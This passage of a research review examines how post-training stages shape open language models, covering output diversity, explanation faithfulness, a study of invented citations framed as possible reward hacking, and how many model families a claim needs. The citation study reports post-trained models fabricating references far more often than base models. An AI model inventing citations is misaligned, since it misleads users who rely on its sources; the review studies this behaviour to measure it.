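A model's ability also affects its measured diversity, because wrong answers add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on one coding test. A weaker open model can therefore look more diverse just because it makes a wider range of mistakes.

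Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, followed a different property through Olmo 3's training. They asked models to make predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Another model then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

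If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 30%, because it closes 9 of the 30 points that were left.

The score generally rose during post-training at both 7B and 32B, and reached 34.3% in the final 32B Think model. But it fell when Ai2 trained the shared SFT checkpoint further on Instruct's SFT data. So even for Olmo 3, it would be too broad to conclude that SFT makes explanations more faithful. Mayne and colleagues warn that the whole pattern may be specific to this family. Seeing similar results at both sizes does little to remove that doubt, since both have similar training stages and data.

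### Invented citations in two families

Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) directly compared two model families using 900 questions about American case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but seldom-cited works, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi published the predictions and analysis plan before running any model.

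The study covers four checkpoints each of Tulu 3 8B and Tulu 3 70B, both built on Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 13B. Each model answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases, then used a language model with web search to review those the databases did not confirm.

For questions about seldom-cited works, the estimated probability that an answer contained an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final models. Most of the increase came during SFT. Across all questions, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times those of the base models after SFT and 17 times after DPO, and did not rise further in the last stage. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, the increase was not steepest for seldom-cited works.

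Part of the increase comes from citing more often. The table shows the share of answers with any citation, real or invented.

| Stage | Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| SFT | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| DPO | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| Final | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

The three series agree closely, but they represent only two base families and two recipes, as Naboulsi acknowledges. The recipes are also not independent, because Ai2 wrote both and adapted OLMo 2's from Tulu 3's. The agreement may therefore mainly reflect what this kind of recipe does.

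Adding one more family changed part of the result. In the first three base models, asking for citations made invented ones rarer. Naboulsi then tested the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, and asking for citations raised its rate of invented ones from 47.8% to 71.7%, as it does in post-trained models. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Instruction data in Qwen's pretraining is an obvious possible cause, but nobody outside the company can check. The finding about post-trained models held up much better. With the added models included, asking for citations raised their rate of invented ones from 35% to 75%.

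The exact percentages are uncertain because the judging model was right only about four times in five when it called a citation invented, and one person wrote all the labels used to check it. A probe on Tulu 3 8B could distinguish invented citations from real ones on new questions, with an AUC of 0.886. Naboulsi did not repeat this on OLMo 2, so the internal evidence covers only one of the two model families in which the study examined the behaviour.

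### How many families and recipes

If a finding holds in a fraction p of all model families, the probability that n randomly chosen families all show it is pⁿ. At the usual 5% level, agreement between two families is compatible with a finding that holds in only 22% of families. The figure is 37% for three families, 55% for five and 74% for ten. In practice the evidence is weaker, because families share web pages, teacher models and recipes.

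No number of families is right for every paper, but these seem reasonable minimums:

- For a claim about a named model, that model is enough.
- For a claim that a mechanism is common, test at least three families that different developers pretrained separately, including one fully open family. Report the families where it failed, and write "in all three families" rather than "in language models".
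- For a claim about what a training stage does, use at least two base models and two independently designed recipes, and apply each recipe to each base. With only one recipe per base, a difference could come from either. At least one recipe should also cover two sizes, given the disagreement in OLMo 2.
- To estimate how much the effect varies between families, use more. Naboulsi recommends more than four families with both base and post-trained checkpoints.

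Few groups can meet the third standard at present, because most of the public checkpoints from separate training stages come from Ai2. A study that uses only those checkpoints should name the recipe in its conclusion. If the budget allows one more model, one from another developer's family is usually a better choice than another size from the same family, since the two sizes of Tulu 3 share a recipe and much of their data.
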